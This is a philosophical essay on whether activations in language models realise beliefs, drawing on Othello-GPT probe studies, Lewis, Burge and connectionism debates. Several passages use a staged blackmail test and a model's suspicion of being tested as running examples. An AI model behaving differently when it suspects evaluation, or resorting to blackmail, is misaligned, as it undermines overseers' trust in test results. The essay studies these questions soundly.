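A mapping that holds over a range holds over every part of it, so one failure within a single context is also a failure at every wider level. Failures don't pass down the scale in the same way. Let W(M, c) mean that the mapping M gives the right answers in context c. Then

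there is no M such that W(M, c) for every c

is compatible with

for every c, there is some M such that W(M, c).

Putnam and Fodor argued for a statement of the first kind, with species or types of machine in place of contexts. Their arguments give no reason to deny the second, but they don't establish it either, since a wide mapping can fail because part of the range has no mapping at all.

Narrow mappings are also easier to rig. If each context contains only one run, some mapping always works, because researchers can pair whatever activation occurred with any belief they choose. A narrow mapping is useful only if it gives the right answers for runs that researchers did not use to construct it, and if they can tell which context a run belongs to without already knowing what the model believed.

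### A toy network

A very small network can show how a mapping might fail across contexts but hold within each one. The network has two inputs, p and s, each of which is either +1 or −1. Think of p as a fact that the network has to report and s as some feature of the context. The network computes one hidden value and then its output:

h = s · p
output = s · h

Since s · s = 1, the output is always p. There are only four cases:

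| p | s | h | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Suppose researchers train a probe to predict p from h alone. For each value of h, p is +1 in one case and −1 in the other, so if the four cases are equally common, the probe is right 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. If the researchers hold s fixed, a probe scores 100 per cent, but it must predict that p equals h when s is +1 and that p equals −h when s is −1.

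If the researchers flip the sign of h and leave s alone, the output becomes s · (−h), which is −p, so the network gives the opposite answer in every run. The answer therefore always depends on h, though anyone who had seen only the 50 per cent score might have concluded that h has nothing to do with it. What a given value of h stands for depends on s.

A uniform mapping returns once the researchers take s into account:

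p = s · h

This equation is true in all four cases, so the first probe failed because it covered too little of the network. The kind of probe also matters. A linear probe multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results, and checks whether the total passes a threshold. Even if it receives both h and s, it can get at most three of the four cases right, because the answer depends on the product of the two. A probe that can multiply them gets all four right.

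It matters that researchers can observe the input s for themselves. If h were random and had no connection with p, they could still calculate h · p after each run, call the result s, and claim that p = s · h every time. The equation would be true by algebra and would predict nothing. Flipping h would reveal the problem, because the network's answer would stay the same.

### The Othello experiments

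Research on Othello-GPT, a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, followed a similar course. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on some of the roughly 140,000 championship games they had collected. The first version's preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that used one of the four possible openings still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

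Their first probes for black, white and empty squares were linear, and did badly. The error rate never fell below 20%, compared with almost 27% for a network with random weights. The 1.7% error rate came from non-linear probes, which can combine activations in more complicated ways.

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's output changed for one chosen square. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. On 1,000 positions that can occur in a real game, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. They concluded that the network represents the board, and that the representation is not linear.

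Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the version trained on random games and found that the trouble was with the categories. Othello players take turns, and the network has to predict moves for both of them. So instead of asking whether a disc was black or white, they asked whether it belonged to the current player ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The best accuracy of each kind of probe at any layer was:

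| Probe | Categories | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The toy network explains the pattern. For an occupied square, let c be +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let t be +1 at the odd-numbered positions in the list of moves, where black counts as "mine", and −1 at the even-numbered ones. Then

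m = t · c

is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". The colour c corresponds to p in the toy network, t corresponds to s, and m corresponds to h. A linear probe can read m directly, but to get the colour it would have to multiply m by t. (It is a coincidence that 75% is also the most a linear probe can score on the toy network, since the Othello probes had to recognise empty squares as well.)

If Li and colleagues had looked only at odd-numbered positions, "black" and "mine" would have been the same label, and their linear probes should have done very well. They would have found a real regularity, but it would have reversed at every even-numbered position.

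The comparison is inexact because the toy network has to report p, and so multiplies by s a second time, while Othello-GPT may never need to work out a disc's colour. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules about legal moves depend only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. It also reports accuracies for "mine or yours" that rise from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last. The non-linear probe could recover a disc's colour because the colour follows from whose disc it is and whose turn it is.

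Interventions on single positions could not have revealed this, because at any one point in a game, changing a disc from black to white also changes it from "mine" to "yours" or the reverse. Both readings therefore predict the same new legal moves. Nanda and colleagues changed squares by adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" vector to the activations, and averaged 0.10 errors, about as good as the earlier method's 0.12. The reason to favour their reading is that one simple rule works at every turn.

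Whether a mapping is uniform depends partly on the categories researchers bring to it. Nanda and colleagues imagine finding a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance, or a linear representation of distance squared, which appears in Newton's law of gravity. The choice isn't arbitrary, because it can matter which quantity the rest of the network uses. But a probe may fail because researchers chose the wrong proposition for it to detect.

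The "mine or yours" mapping has limits even within this one model. From around the thirtieth move, the network often had the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could first read the whole board correctly. It may have a second, simpler method for late positions, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. It still used the board, though. When Nanda and colleagues altered squares in 1,000 late positions, its predictions averaged 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without the intervention. A researcher who reads the board from one late activation would probably be right about the board, but could be wrong to assume that the network's move depended on all of it.

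### Separately trained networks

Li and colleagues trained two versions of a network with the same design, one on championship games and the other on random games. Both represented the board, but the lowest error rate for non-linear probes was 9.4% on the championship version and 1.7% on the other. The versions also used the board differently. For each square, Li and colleagues measured how much the probability of the predicted move changed when they altered the network's representation of that square. In the random-game version, the squares that mattered were mostly the ones that made the move legal. In the championship version, many others mattered too, as one might expect of a network trained on games between experts trying to win. A probe for one version would need refitting for use on the other. Llama's truth direction also changed with retraining.

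To compare networks of different designs, researchers need a method that doesn't assume that their activations line up. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose one that can tell whether two models use the same algorithm without anyone having to say what the algorithm is. It has three steps:

1. Make a variant of the first model by altering parts of it that play no role in the task, so that the variant still works in the same way.
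2. Check whether the first model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the second model, where closeness means how well a linear transformation turns one set of activations into the other.
3. Repeat this many times, with the models in both roles.

If the two models work the same way, a model should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, and the score is near 1. If a model is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

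They first tried the method on networks whose algorithms they had written by hand. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list, and two counted and looked for duplicates. They made 100 networks for each algorithm, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate, so their answers alone would hardly distinguish them. The average score was 0.43 between the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between a sorting algorithm and a counting one.

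They then compared models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use one mechanism for this task and that Pythia models of all sizes use a different one. The scores agreed with those findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and only 0.13 between them, although two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

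On this task, mappings seem to extend across model sizes within a family but not across families, so narrower regularities remained even though mappings failed across architectures. The evidence is limited because it concerns one simple grammatical task, and the method relied on other people's work to decide which parts of each model were irrelevant. The method also compares algorithms rather than beliefs. Sun and Toneva note that one algorithm can correspond to many mechanisms and one mechanism to many algorithms, so a high score does not identify a single correct description of what either model is doing.

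McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, regard deep neural networks as the most plausible man-made examples so far of systems that share psychological capacities with people, though they add that nobody has yet shown conclusively that a particular network is one. If beliefs are multiply realisable, meaning that many kinds of system can have them, then a belief can't be the same thing as a kind of brain state. McGrath and Russin mainly argue against philosophers who infer from this that psychologists can ignore the brain. They imagine someone working out the rules of chess by watching people play. People can play chess with coconuts, so a piece's shape isn't part of what makes it a pawn. Yet if all the pieces in the front row look alike, that is a good clue that they move alike. Similarly, the details of one model can be evidence about what that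 model believes, even if no other model shares them.

McGrath and Russin also discuss William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale's defence of the claim that mental states are identical to brain states. Bechtel and Mundale argue that neuroscientists classify brain areas partly by what they do, so different species may share a brain state despite their chemical differences. McGrath and Russin reply that if the idea of a brain area is stretched to include parts of an artificial network, only function is left, and the "brain state" is itself multiply realisable. A uniform mapping between networks can have the same defect. Every version of Othello-GPT may represent the board, but knowing this doesn't help someone find the representation in a new version.

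### One belief, two mechanisms

The thought log Chalmers proposed would contain the same entry for any two networks that believe "p or q". One objection is that the networks may have this belief through different mechanisms, and the difference can affect what they do later. Suppose two networks have both stored that a meeting is on Monday. Network A has also stored, separately, that the meeting is on Monday or Tuesday. Network B has not, but it can infer this from "Monday" when asked. Both answer yes to "Is it on Monday?" and to "Is it on Monday or Tuesday?"

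Now someone tells both networks that the meeting is not on Monday after all. Network A may keep its other stored belief and conclude that the meeting is on Tuesday. Network B has lost its only reason for saying "Monday or Tuesday", so it should say that it doesn't know. Lists of what each network believed beforehand would have been identical, so no one could have predicted this disagreement from them.

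Chalmers could reply that the log should record what each belief is based on, or how much computation the network needs to produce it. The objector can answer that a description of the mechanism already contains this information, which would make the log an inferior summary. The objection is strong against using a list of beliefs to predict behaviour in untested situations, but much weaker as a reason to deny that both networks have the belief. One person may likewise remember a conclusion while another works it out afresh, and we don't usually say that only one of them believes it.

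The difference in mechanism does affect which states researchers should change. To stop network B from believing that the meeting is on Monday or Tuesday, they would only have to delete "Monday". In network A, they would also have to find and delete the second stored belief.

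## What makes a state a belief with a particular content

Networks A and B can both believe that the meeting is on Monday or Tuesday, even though different mechanisms lie behind the two beliefs. So something other than the mechanism must make each of them that belief. One influential answer is the belief's causal role, meaning what tends to bring the belief about and what the belief tends to bring about in turn. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, used this answer to argue that mental states are physical states:

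1. Mental state M is the state that occupies causal role R, because that is what the name of M means.
2. Neural state N is the state that occupies causal role R, as physiologists may one day discover.
3. So M is N.

Identity theorists had usually supposed that scientists would first match mental states with neural ones, and then declare them identical to keep their theories simple. In Lewis's argument, the identity follows from the premises, so scientists don't need to declare it.

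### Identifying a belief by its role

In Lewis's illustration, a detective tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body, that X was once Mr Body's partner in the gold fields, that Y set a bomb in the attic, and so on. The guests have never heard these names, but they understand them, because X is whoever did what X does in the story. If they then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum. That conclusion depends on the story but doesn't require any generalisation about people like Plum.

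Lewis treats everyday psychology as a story of this kind. It consists of platitudes about how mental states, perceptions and behaviour affect one another, and it introduces all its terms together. Let T(x₁, …, xₙ) be these platitudes with a variable in place of each name of a mental state. The mental states are then the states that together make T true, or nearly true, since a few platitudes may be wrong.

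The argument therefore depends on general truths about roles. These are not strict laws, because they concern only what people in certain states tend to do. They also leave open what fills the roles, so they are compatible with local identities, which Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind*, wrote as

M-in-K = P

where K is a kind of thing in which physical state P occupies M's role. He thought there might soon be artificial intelligences in which states very unlike ours filled the same roles.

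Suppose the suspicion of being tested is whatever state tends to arise from signs that a situation is artificial, and tends to make whoever has it behave more carefully and mention a possible test if asked. If a pattern of activation in one version of Claude has these causes and effects, then that pattern is the suspicion in that version.

K can be small, but reducing it to a single run causes a problem. An activation that merely happened to precede Claude's harmless reply would not occupy the role of suspicion. Lewis held that only states "causally related in the proper lawful way to behavior" can occupy that role. There must be facts about what similar activations would do given other prompts and goals, so the second premise requires a local regularity.

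One might try to define the roles for single events instead. Lewis doubted that this would be easy, because roles include preventing things as well as causing them. Pain tends to prevent undivided attention, and when it does, there is no event of undivided attention for the pain to be related to. The same problem arises if Claude's suspicion prevented a threat. A defender of roles for single events could answer that if this activation had been different, the model would have written a threat. That seems to be a claim about one event, even if we can only check it by running the model again.

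*Of Mice and Madmen*, an undated draft, raises a different problem, arguing that Lewis's recipe would let us interpret anyone as having any consistent set of beliefs and desires. The recipe relies on what is typical of a population, but one could swap the states that particular members are in without changing anything typical of the population. A natural repair is to give more weight to what a state does in the individual who has it, which researchers can test in a model.

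Lewis was more confident about whole systems of beliefs and desires than about single beliefs, and he left open whether the single beliefs in such a system are separate states.

### Information and use

A role can distinguish belief from desire or pain, but a belief also has a content, such as that the meeting is on Monday. Everyday psychology can't contain a platitude about each proposition, because there are too many. Lewis suggested that belief is one relation between people and propositions, much as temperature in degrees Celsius is one relation between objects and numbers. A theory of content then has to explain which proposition is the content of each belief state.

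Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, finds two ideas behind most such theories. According to the first, a state represents what it carries information about. Some neurons represent edges at a certain angle, for example, because they fire when such an edge is in view. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a strict definition from the philosopher Fred Dretske, on which a state s carries the information that p if and only if, given certain background conditions,

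P(p | s) = 1

and a looser one on which s only has to make p more probable:

P(p | s) > P(p)

If carrying information were enough for representing, the looser definition would give a single state too many contents. An activation that makes it more probable that Claude is in a test also makes it more probable that the prompt contains an oddly convenient secret, and that a safety researcher wrote the prompt. Under the strict definition, a state s that occurs only when p is true could never be a false belief that p. To allow for error, Dretske fixed a state's content by the information it carried at the end of a learning period, so that the state could later occur when that content was false. For a language model, the learning period would presumably be training.

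The second idea is that a state's content depends on its use, meaning what the state leads to. Chalmers discusses an experiment where researchers retrained one layer of a language model, GPT-J, until it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The model then also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as expected if it believed the tower was there. But given "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". So it is doubtful that the change gave the model a belief about where the tower is. The altered state may have had a narrower content, or it may only have affected how the model continued text that mentions the tower.

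The two ideas can conflict. A random number generator could, by chance, produce a network with exactly the same weights as Claude. That network would have had no learning period, so on Dretske's account its states would represent nothing, but on a pure use account they would represent whatever Claude's do.

Chalmers thinks that the information a state carries explains its content well in perception, and that the state's use explains it well for abstract concepts such as addition and democracy, although use is often compatible with several contents. Philosophers increasingly combine the two approaches.

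Others have added a structural requirement that representations stand in the same relations to one another as the things they represent, as the symbols on a map do. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave the language model GPT-3 grids of 0s containing a single 1 and asked for the direction of the 1. After seeing examples of only northerly and easterly directions, the model could also identify south and west, even when the researchers rotated the grids so that the labels no longer matched ordinary usage. This is good evidence that the model had learned how directions are related. But it also suggests that structure alone can't determine content, since the same structure fits more than one way of pairing words with directions.

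The philosopher Jacqueline Harding turned information and use into conditions for deciding when a probe has found a representation. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, summarise her three conditions, which she proposed for linguistic properties such as grammatical number:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses the activations in the right way to perform its task.
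- Misrepresentation: the activations could, in principle, be wrong about the property.

In the prompt "I ate these", a probe might be able to tell from the model's activation on "these" that the word is plural. Researchers could then replace the plural pattern with the singular one. If this makes "apple" more likely than "apples" as the next word, the model was using the information. The altered activation also misrepresents the word, which is still plural in the prompt.

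If an activation can be wrong, its content in a single run is not simply whatever is true in that run. Something outside the run has to determine what would make the activation correct. This could be training, or what similar activations do in other runs.

However, the whole pattern need not have occurred before. Chalmers describes probes that Feng and colleagues designed to detect a name, such as Greg, a country, such as Italy, and whether the model has bound the two together. From the results, we can read off the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. Even if a model bound that name to that country only once, the combination would have a definite content because its parts occur elsewhere. We can understand a sentence we have never heard before for the same reason.

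### Four conditions for belief

Grammatical number is an easier target than belief, because it is fairly clear what a model should do with a plural. With people, one can find out whether someone thinks P is more likely than Q by offering a dollar if P or a dollar if Q, and seeing which they choose. A language model can't collect the dollar, and may not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose to look inside the model for a representation of truth, and they give four conditions for it to count as belief-like:

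1. Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
2. Coherence: it is roughly consistent, across rewordings and across combinations of sentences.
3. Uniformity: the same method of decoding works across different subjects.
4. Use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

Each condition is a matter of degree. The more fully a representation meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

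Herrmann and Levinstein make accuracy a condition, even though beliefs can be false, because we attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain its success, and false beliefs would rarely do that. They compare attributing beliefs to a model with interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one starts with whether it is raining and leaves monetary policy for later. But researchers can check accuracy only on settled questions, where other properties coincide with truth. A state that tracked what most Westerners believe, or what is easy to verify online, might be just as accurate on those questions.

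Coherence eliminates some of these rivals. If a model gives a high score to "the cup is to the right of the dog", it should also give one to "the dog is to the left of the cup". If the scores are degrees of belief, they should obey the laws of probability:

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

Researchers can check whether a model's probabilities are coherent even where nobody knows the answer. No one knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but the probabilities a model assigns to the two should add up to 1. Coherence alone doesn't make a state a belief, because a consistent fiction is as coherent as the truth. Accuracy alone isn't sufficient either, and probes that relied on only one of the two have failed on sentences as simple as negations.

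It is harder to test whether a model uses a representation of a belief than whether it uses one of grammar. True beliefs should help a model whether it aims to inform people or deceive them, but it will behave very differently in each case. To recognise a belief by its effects, researchers need some idea of what else the model is computing and what it aims to do. This is why Davidson thought that nobody could define a belief by its behavioural effects alone.

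Herrmann and Levinstein consider Harding's third condition redundant for belief, since anything that represents whether sentences are true can give some of them the wrong truth value.

### Whether a belief needs a uniform code

Requiring uniformity makes the test depend partly on a claim about types of state. A state might be accurate, coherent and used in the right way within one subject and still fail because the model represents truth differently in other subjects.

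Uniformity would be greatest if a single direction at one layer represented truth for every sentence, and least if no direction worked even within a narrow subject. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall in between. If a model used the same direction for two subjects but swapped true and false, they would count that as two codes. In the toy network, changing s similarly reverses what h stands for.

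Yet p = s · h holds throughout the toy network. Lewis warned against seeing variation where a common description is available. He imagined two mechanical calculators of the same design, which store the number to be carried in one of two registers, depending on the position of a switch. Lewis would say that carrying seventeen is, in both machines, a state of whichever register the switch selects, even if that is register A in one and register B in the other.

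Herrmann and Levinstein similarly think that what counts as a uniform representation depends on the methods researchers have. If researchers had a theory of where to look for each belief, a model could count as highly uniform even if its beliefs were at different layers.

A better decoding method could make a model's representations count as uniform without changing any of them. They would hardly become beliefs as a result, so it is hard to see how uniformity could be part of what a belief is. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, and they accept that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, though not a single belief-like representation.

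Suppose a model uses one direction in its activations for the truth of statements about cities and an unrelated one for statements about numbers. In one run, it judges that Paris is in France because of what it learned in training, and this judgment leads it to answer questions and plan a journey correctly. Now suppose the developer retrains the model and changes only the direction for numbers. Later judgments like the one about Paris would have much the same causes and effects as before, so it would be strange if they were no longer beliefs.

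The code for numbers would matter if it prevented the two sets of beliefs from working together. Belief seems to require this kind of integration. Someone deciding whether she can afford a flight to Paris needs her beliefs about Paris and her beliefs about her bank balance. If nothing in a model could combine the two, that would count against calling either of them beliefs. But combining them doesn't require a common code. An office can keep some records on paper and others on a computer, as long as the staff consult both.

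A particular internal state could be a belief even if the model doesn't represent truth in the same way across subjects, but this would be harder to show. Within a narrow subject, many properties coincide with truth, and a representation might track one of them instead. If a representation tracks truth across many subjects, fewer other properties could explain its success, and it can also be evidence of what a model believes where nobody knows the right answer. Without that uniformity, researchers have to rule out the other properties separately in each subject, and evidence about cities may not help with numbers.

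### Belief, acceptance and supposition

A barrister may accept that her client is innocent and let this guide everything she says in court. If she accepts it without believing it, she won't rely on it when the client offers to look after her children.

Suppositions usually don't last as long as beliefs. In an example from Chalmers, someone supposes that it is raining today and concludes that if it is raining, the match will be cancelled. After that they no longer need the supposition, and it gives them no reason to take an umbrella.

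Representing another person's belief is also different from holding it yourself. If you know that the shop has closed but Ann thinks it's open, you expect her to walk there, and you don't go yourself. A language model has to track characters' beliefs in the same way when it reads a story.

In each example, someone represents a proposition without believing it, and the representation differs from a belief in how the person uses it. We can use a belief for any purpose to which it is relevant, whereas the barrister accepts a proposition for her work in court, and we use what we know of Ann's belief mainly to predict what Ann will do.

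The nature of belief requires that a single state be able to serve many purposes, but not that it resemble the model's other beliefs. Whether an activation that exists only during one run meets this requirement depends partly on what it would have done if the purpose had been different.

Suppose the instructions for the blackmail scenario told Claude to treat the engineer as fictional, and researchers found an activation with the content that he is fictional. If Claude would still have urged someone to call an ambulance on reading that the engineer had collapsed, then it had probably accepted that he was fictional without believing it. If it would have treated the collapse only as part of the story, belief is more plausible. Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can separate acceptance from belief, and they seem right about probes alone, because a probe would give the same reading in the original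 run either way. In some runs, neither description may be better, because a model that performs one short task has little opportunity to use a representation for anything else.

### Burge's objection to token identity

A state's causes and effects may extend well beyond the system that has it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* (2002), externalists about content hold that having certain beliefs requires being related to the environment in the right way. Putnam argued for a similar claim about words by imagining a planet, Twin Earth, exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and lakes is a substance called XYZ instead of H₂O. Its inhabitants' word "water" refers to XYZ. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* credits Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge with extending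 the conclusion from words to beliefs.

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the Mental*, argued that what a person believes also depends on how other people use words. In his example, a patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only joints. Burge then supposes that everything inside the patient is the same, but that other people use the word "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. According to Burge, the patient would then have no beliefs about arthritis, and what he believed might well be true.

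This can become an argument against token identity. Let m be the patient's thought that he has arthritis and b the brain event supposedly identical with it.

1. b could have occurred even if other people had used "arthritis" differently.
2. m could not have occurred in that case, because the patient's thought would have had a different content, and a thought with a different content is a different thought.
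3. If m and b were the same event, neither could have occurred without the other.
4. So m is not b.

The second premise is the controversial one. A written sentence could have meant something else if English had developed differently, while remaining the same marks on the page, and perhaps a thought could likewise have had a different content. In a note, Burge grants the point about sentences but denies that we can simply assume it holds for thoughts. That would assume that thoughts are physical events we can identify without mentioning their content, which is what is in dispute.

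In a reply published in 1987, Davidson compared beliefs to sunburn. Skin is sunburnt only if the sun caused its condition. A lamp could leave another patch of skin in exactly the same condition, but that patch would not be sunburnt. Sunburn is still a condition of the skin. Similarly, an event may count as a certain belief partly because of its causes in the outside world and still be an event inside the head.

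The analogy shows that externalism alone does not rule out token identity. But it does not refute the second premise, because Burge can accept that this particular inflammation could have come from a lamp and still say that a thought couldn't have lacked its content. Lewis's account gives a reason to side with Davidson. If a mental state is whatever occupies a certain role, that same state could have failed to occupy the role, in which case the mental name wouldn't have applied to it. *Externalism and Token‐Identity* (2010) also defends the combination of externalism and token identity against Burge. Token identity is therefore open to those who define beliefs by their roles but not to those who think a thought's content is essential to it.

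Even if Burge is right, an activation can still realise a belief, because realisation doesn't require the two to be one event. The same piece of metal, for example, can be money in one country and a souvenir in another. Burge's objection therefore affects the claim that an activation is strictly identical to a belief, but not the claim that it realises one on a particular occasion.

### Exact copies in different settings

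A company can run many exact copies of one model, so part of this thought experiment is easy to carry out. Suppose that one copy receives the blackmail scenario as a staged test, and another receives identical text from a real company with a real engineer. With the same weights, text and random choices, the two copies compute the same activations, apart from tiny differences that hardware can introduce. Both judge that the engineer is having an affair, but only the second copy's judgment is about a particular man. If externalists are right, the two judgments differ in content, and no probe could detect the difference, because a probe receives only activations.

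So the pattern of activation does not fully determine a belief's content. Burge's conclusion requires a further premise, because the example involves two activations in two computers, each with its own content. The premise is that the first activation could have occurred at the real company but the first judgment could not.

The copies also share a training history, so they presumably mean the same thing by "arthritis". Reproducing Burge's example exactly would require two communities that use the word differently but supply the same training text, which is conceivable but won't happen.

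Chalmers suggests that interpreters could use facts about the environment as well as the model. They could also use only narrow content, which depends only on a system's internal states, or use facts about the environment where they have them and narrow content elsewhere. He holds that every mental state has both narrow and wide content. The narrow content of "water" might be "the clear liquid around here", which picks out H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth.

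Some externalists deny that narrow content exists. Lewis defended narrow content by imagining a brain in a bottle that duplicates yours but has only ever dealt with the computer that feeds it experiences. You and the brain are acquainted with none of the same things, so if all content were wide, you would have no beliefs in common. Lewis thought that you must share beliefs in some good sense. He also explained wide content in terms of narrow content. For example, if someone believes that the liquid she has heard called "water" falls from clouds, and that liquid is H₂O, then she believes of H₂O that it falls from clouds.

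Lewis held that narrow content is very often about oneself. The suspicion of being tested is an example. Suppose both copies of the model judge "I am being tested now". The judgment is true for the copy in the staged test and false for the copy at the real company. But both ascribe the same property to themselves, so their judgments have the same narrow content, and they go on to write the same things in response to the same text. Researchers therefore need narrow content to predict a model's behaviour, and wide content to find out whether the judgment is true and whether a false accusation in the model's output is about a real person.

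An activation's narrow content still depends on the model it occurs in, though. For Lewis, narrow content depends on the typical causal roles of a person's brain states, which depend on the laws of nature and on what kind of creature the person is. In a network, the roles depend on the weights. The same activation, copied into a model with different weights, would have different effects, and there would be no reason to expect it to have the same content. So even a claim about the content of a single activation in a single run is partly a claim about the model that produced it.

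## Whether each belief has a state of its own

Even a claim about one activation in one run assumes that the belief has a state of its own. To say that an activation realised Claude's suspicion that it was being tested, we need some way to separate that activation from whatever realised Claude's other beliefs. If a single undivided state realised all of Claude's beliefs, we couldn't say which part of it was the suspicion.

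Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some neural networks store information in this undivided way. They concluded that if human memory works like such a network, people have no beliefs, just as burning things turned out to release no phlogiston.

### Sixteen propositions in one network

According to Ramsey and colleagues, common sense treats beliefs as functionally discrete states that have a meaning and that cause other beliefs and behaviour. Beliefs are functionally discrete if a person can gain or lose them more or less one at a time, and if one can affect what the person thinks or does while another does not. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, a butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train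 home, but Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs. Clouseau could conclude from either belief that the butler is lying, and he may have used only one of them.

We make the same assumption when we ask whether Claude behaved well in the blackmail run because it suspected a test or because it would not blackmail anybody.

Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network to judge sixteen propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded each proposition as sixteen digits, with eight for the animal and eight for the feature, so that "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. In a standard network of this design, each hidden unit computes

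hⱼ = σ(w₁ⱼx₁ + … + w₁₆ⱼx₁₆ + bⱼ)

where the x's are the digits, the w's are weights, bⱼ is a fixed number called a bias, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The output unit does the same with the four hidden values. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set.

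This network uses 32 of its 64 input weights to judge "Dogs have fur" (the others multiply a zero), along with everything after them. It uses each of these for other propositions too. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that no part of the network represents the proposition that dogs have fur, and that it makes no sense to ask whether that representation played a role in a particular answer. They then trained a second network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed in many places, and no particular difference was the added belief.

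They also argued that the possible networks that store "Dogs have fur" have nothing in common that a theory of networks could describe, a point they credit to Fodor. This is multiple realisation again, and it counts only against claims about types. The argument about shared weights is more serious here because it applies to a single network.

Even if the argument that there are no discrete states succeeds, it takes a further step to conclude that there are no beliefs. Copernicus, for example, showed that people had been badly wrong about the planets without showing that planets don't exist. Ramsey and colleagues admit that nobody has a general rule for telling when a new theory shows that people were wrong about something and when it shows that the thing doesn't exist, so they have to rely on how different the new theory's entities seem from the old ones.

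### Shared weights and separate beliefs

A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knew the system could still erase that sentence and leave the others intact. Ramsey and colleagues considered the objection that their network might likewise store propositions separately in some hidden way. They conceded that this was possible and that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought critics had to show that one was likely.

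A network with only two weights shows that such a code is possible. Let its output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let it store Clouseau's answers to two questions. The number a is +1 if he thinks the hotel is closed and −1 if he thinks it is open, and b does the same for whether the train has stopped running. The input (1, 1) asks about the hotel and (1, −1) asks about the train. Set the weights to

w₁ = (a + b)/2
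w₂ = (a − b)/2

The network computes w₁ + w₂ = a when asked about the hotel and w₁ − w₂ = b when asked about the train. Each weight depends on both answers, so neither weight is the belief about the train. But b cancels out of the reply about the hotel, so the belief about the train plays no part in that reply, even though both weights that store it do. We can also change b from +1 to −1 without affecting a by subtracting 1 from w₁ and adding 1 to w₂.

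Beliefs can therefore be separate even when they share weights. Here, one answer can be changed without changing the other because the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. If a network stored many facts under overlapping inputs, changing one would disturb others, so separateness is a matter of degree and has to be measured.

Egan's general objection, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995), is that Ramsey and colleagues assume without argument that a representation must be a separate, identifiable part of a network to cause anything. A representation spread over many units can still have effects. She also points out that common sense describes beliefs at its own level, and that something discrete at one level of science need not be discrete at the level below. Her example is the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which plays a distinct role in genetics although, she says,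 the chemical structure that realises it may have no distinct role in biochemistry. (Biochemists had traced the condition to a single changed amino acid in the 1950s, but her point doesn't depend on the example.) She cites a simple network by Forster and Saidel in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread across the network.

Common sense does not require that each belief can be lost entirely on its own, either. Egan notes that if Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something and that nobody can ring him.

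Egan's reply shows that a distributed belief can be a cause, but it doesn't explain what makes it true that Clouseau used one belief and not the other, or how we would tell which one he used on a given occasion. In the two-weight network, we can tell from the arithmetic which stored answer reaches the output. To do the same in a large network, we would have to find the equivalent of that arithmetic.

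The argument about shared weights also concerns standing beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues considered whether a belief might be a pattern of activation, but rejected the idea because beliefs outlast such patterns. Egan replies that standing and occurrent beliefs need not have the same kind of explanation, so an occurrent belief could still be a pattern of activation. Claude's suspicion in the blackmail run would be an occurrent belief.

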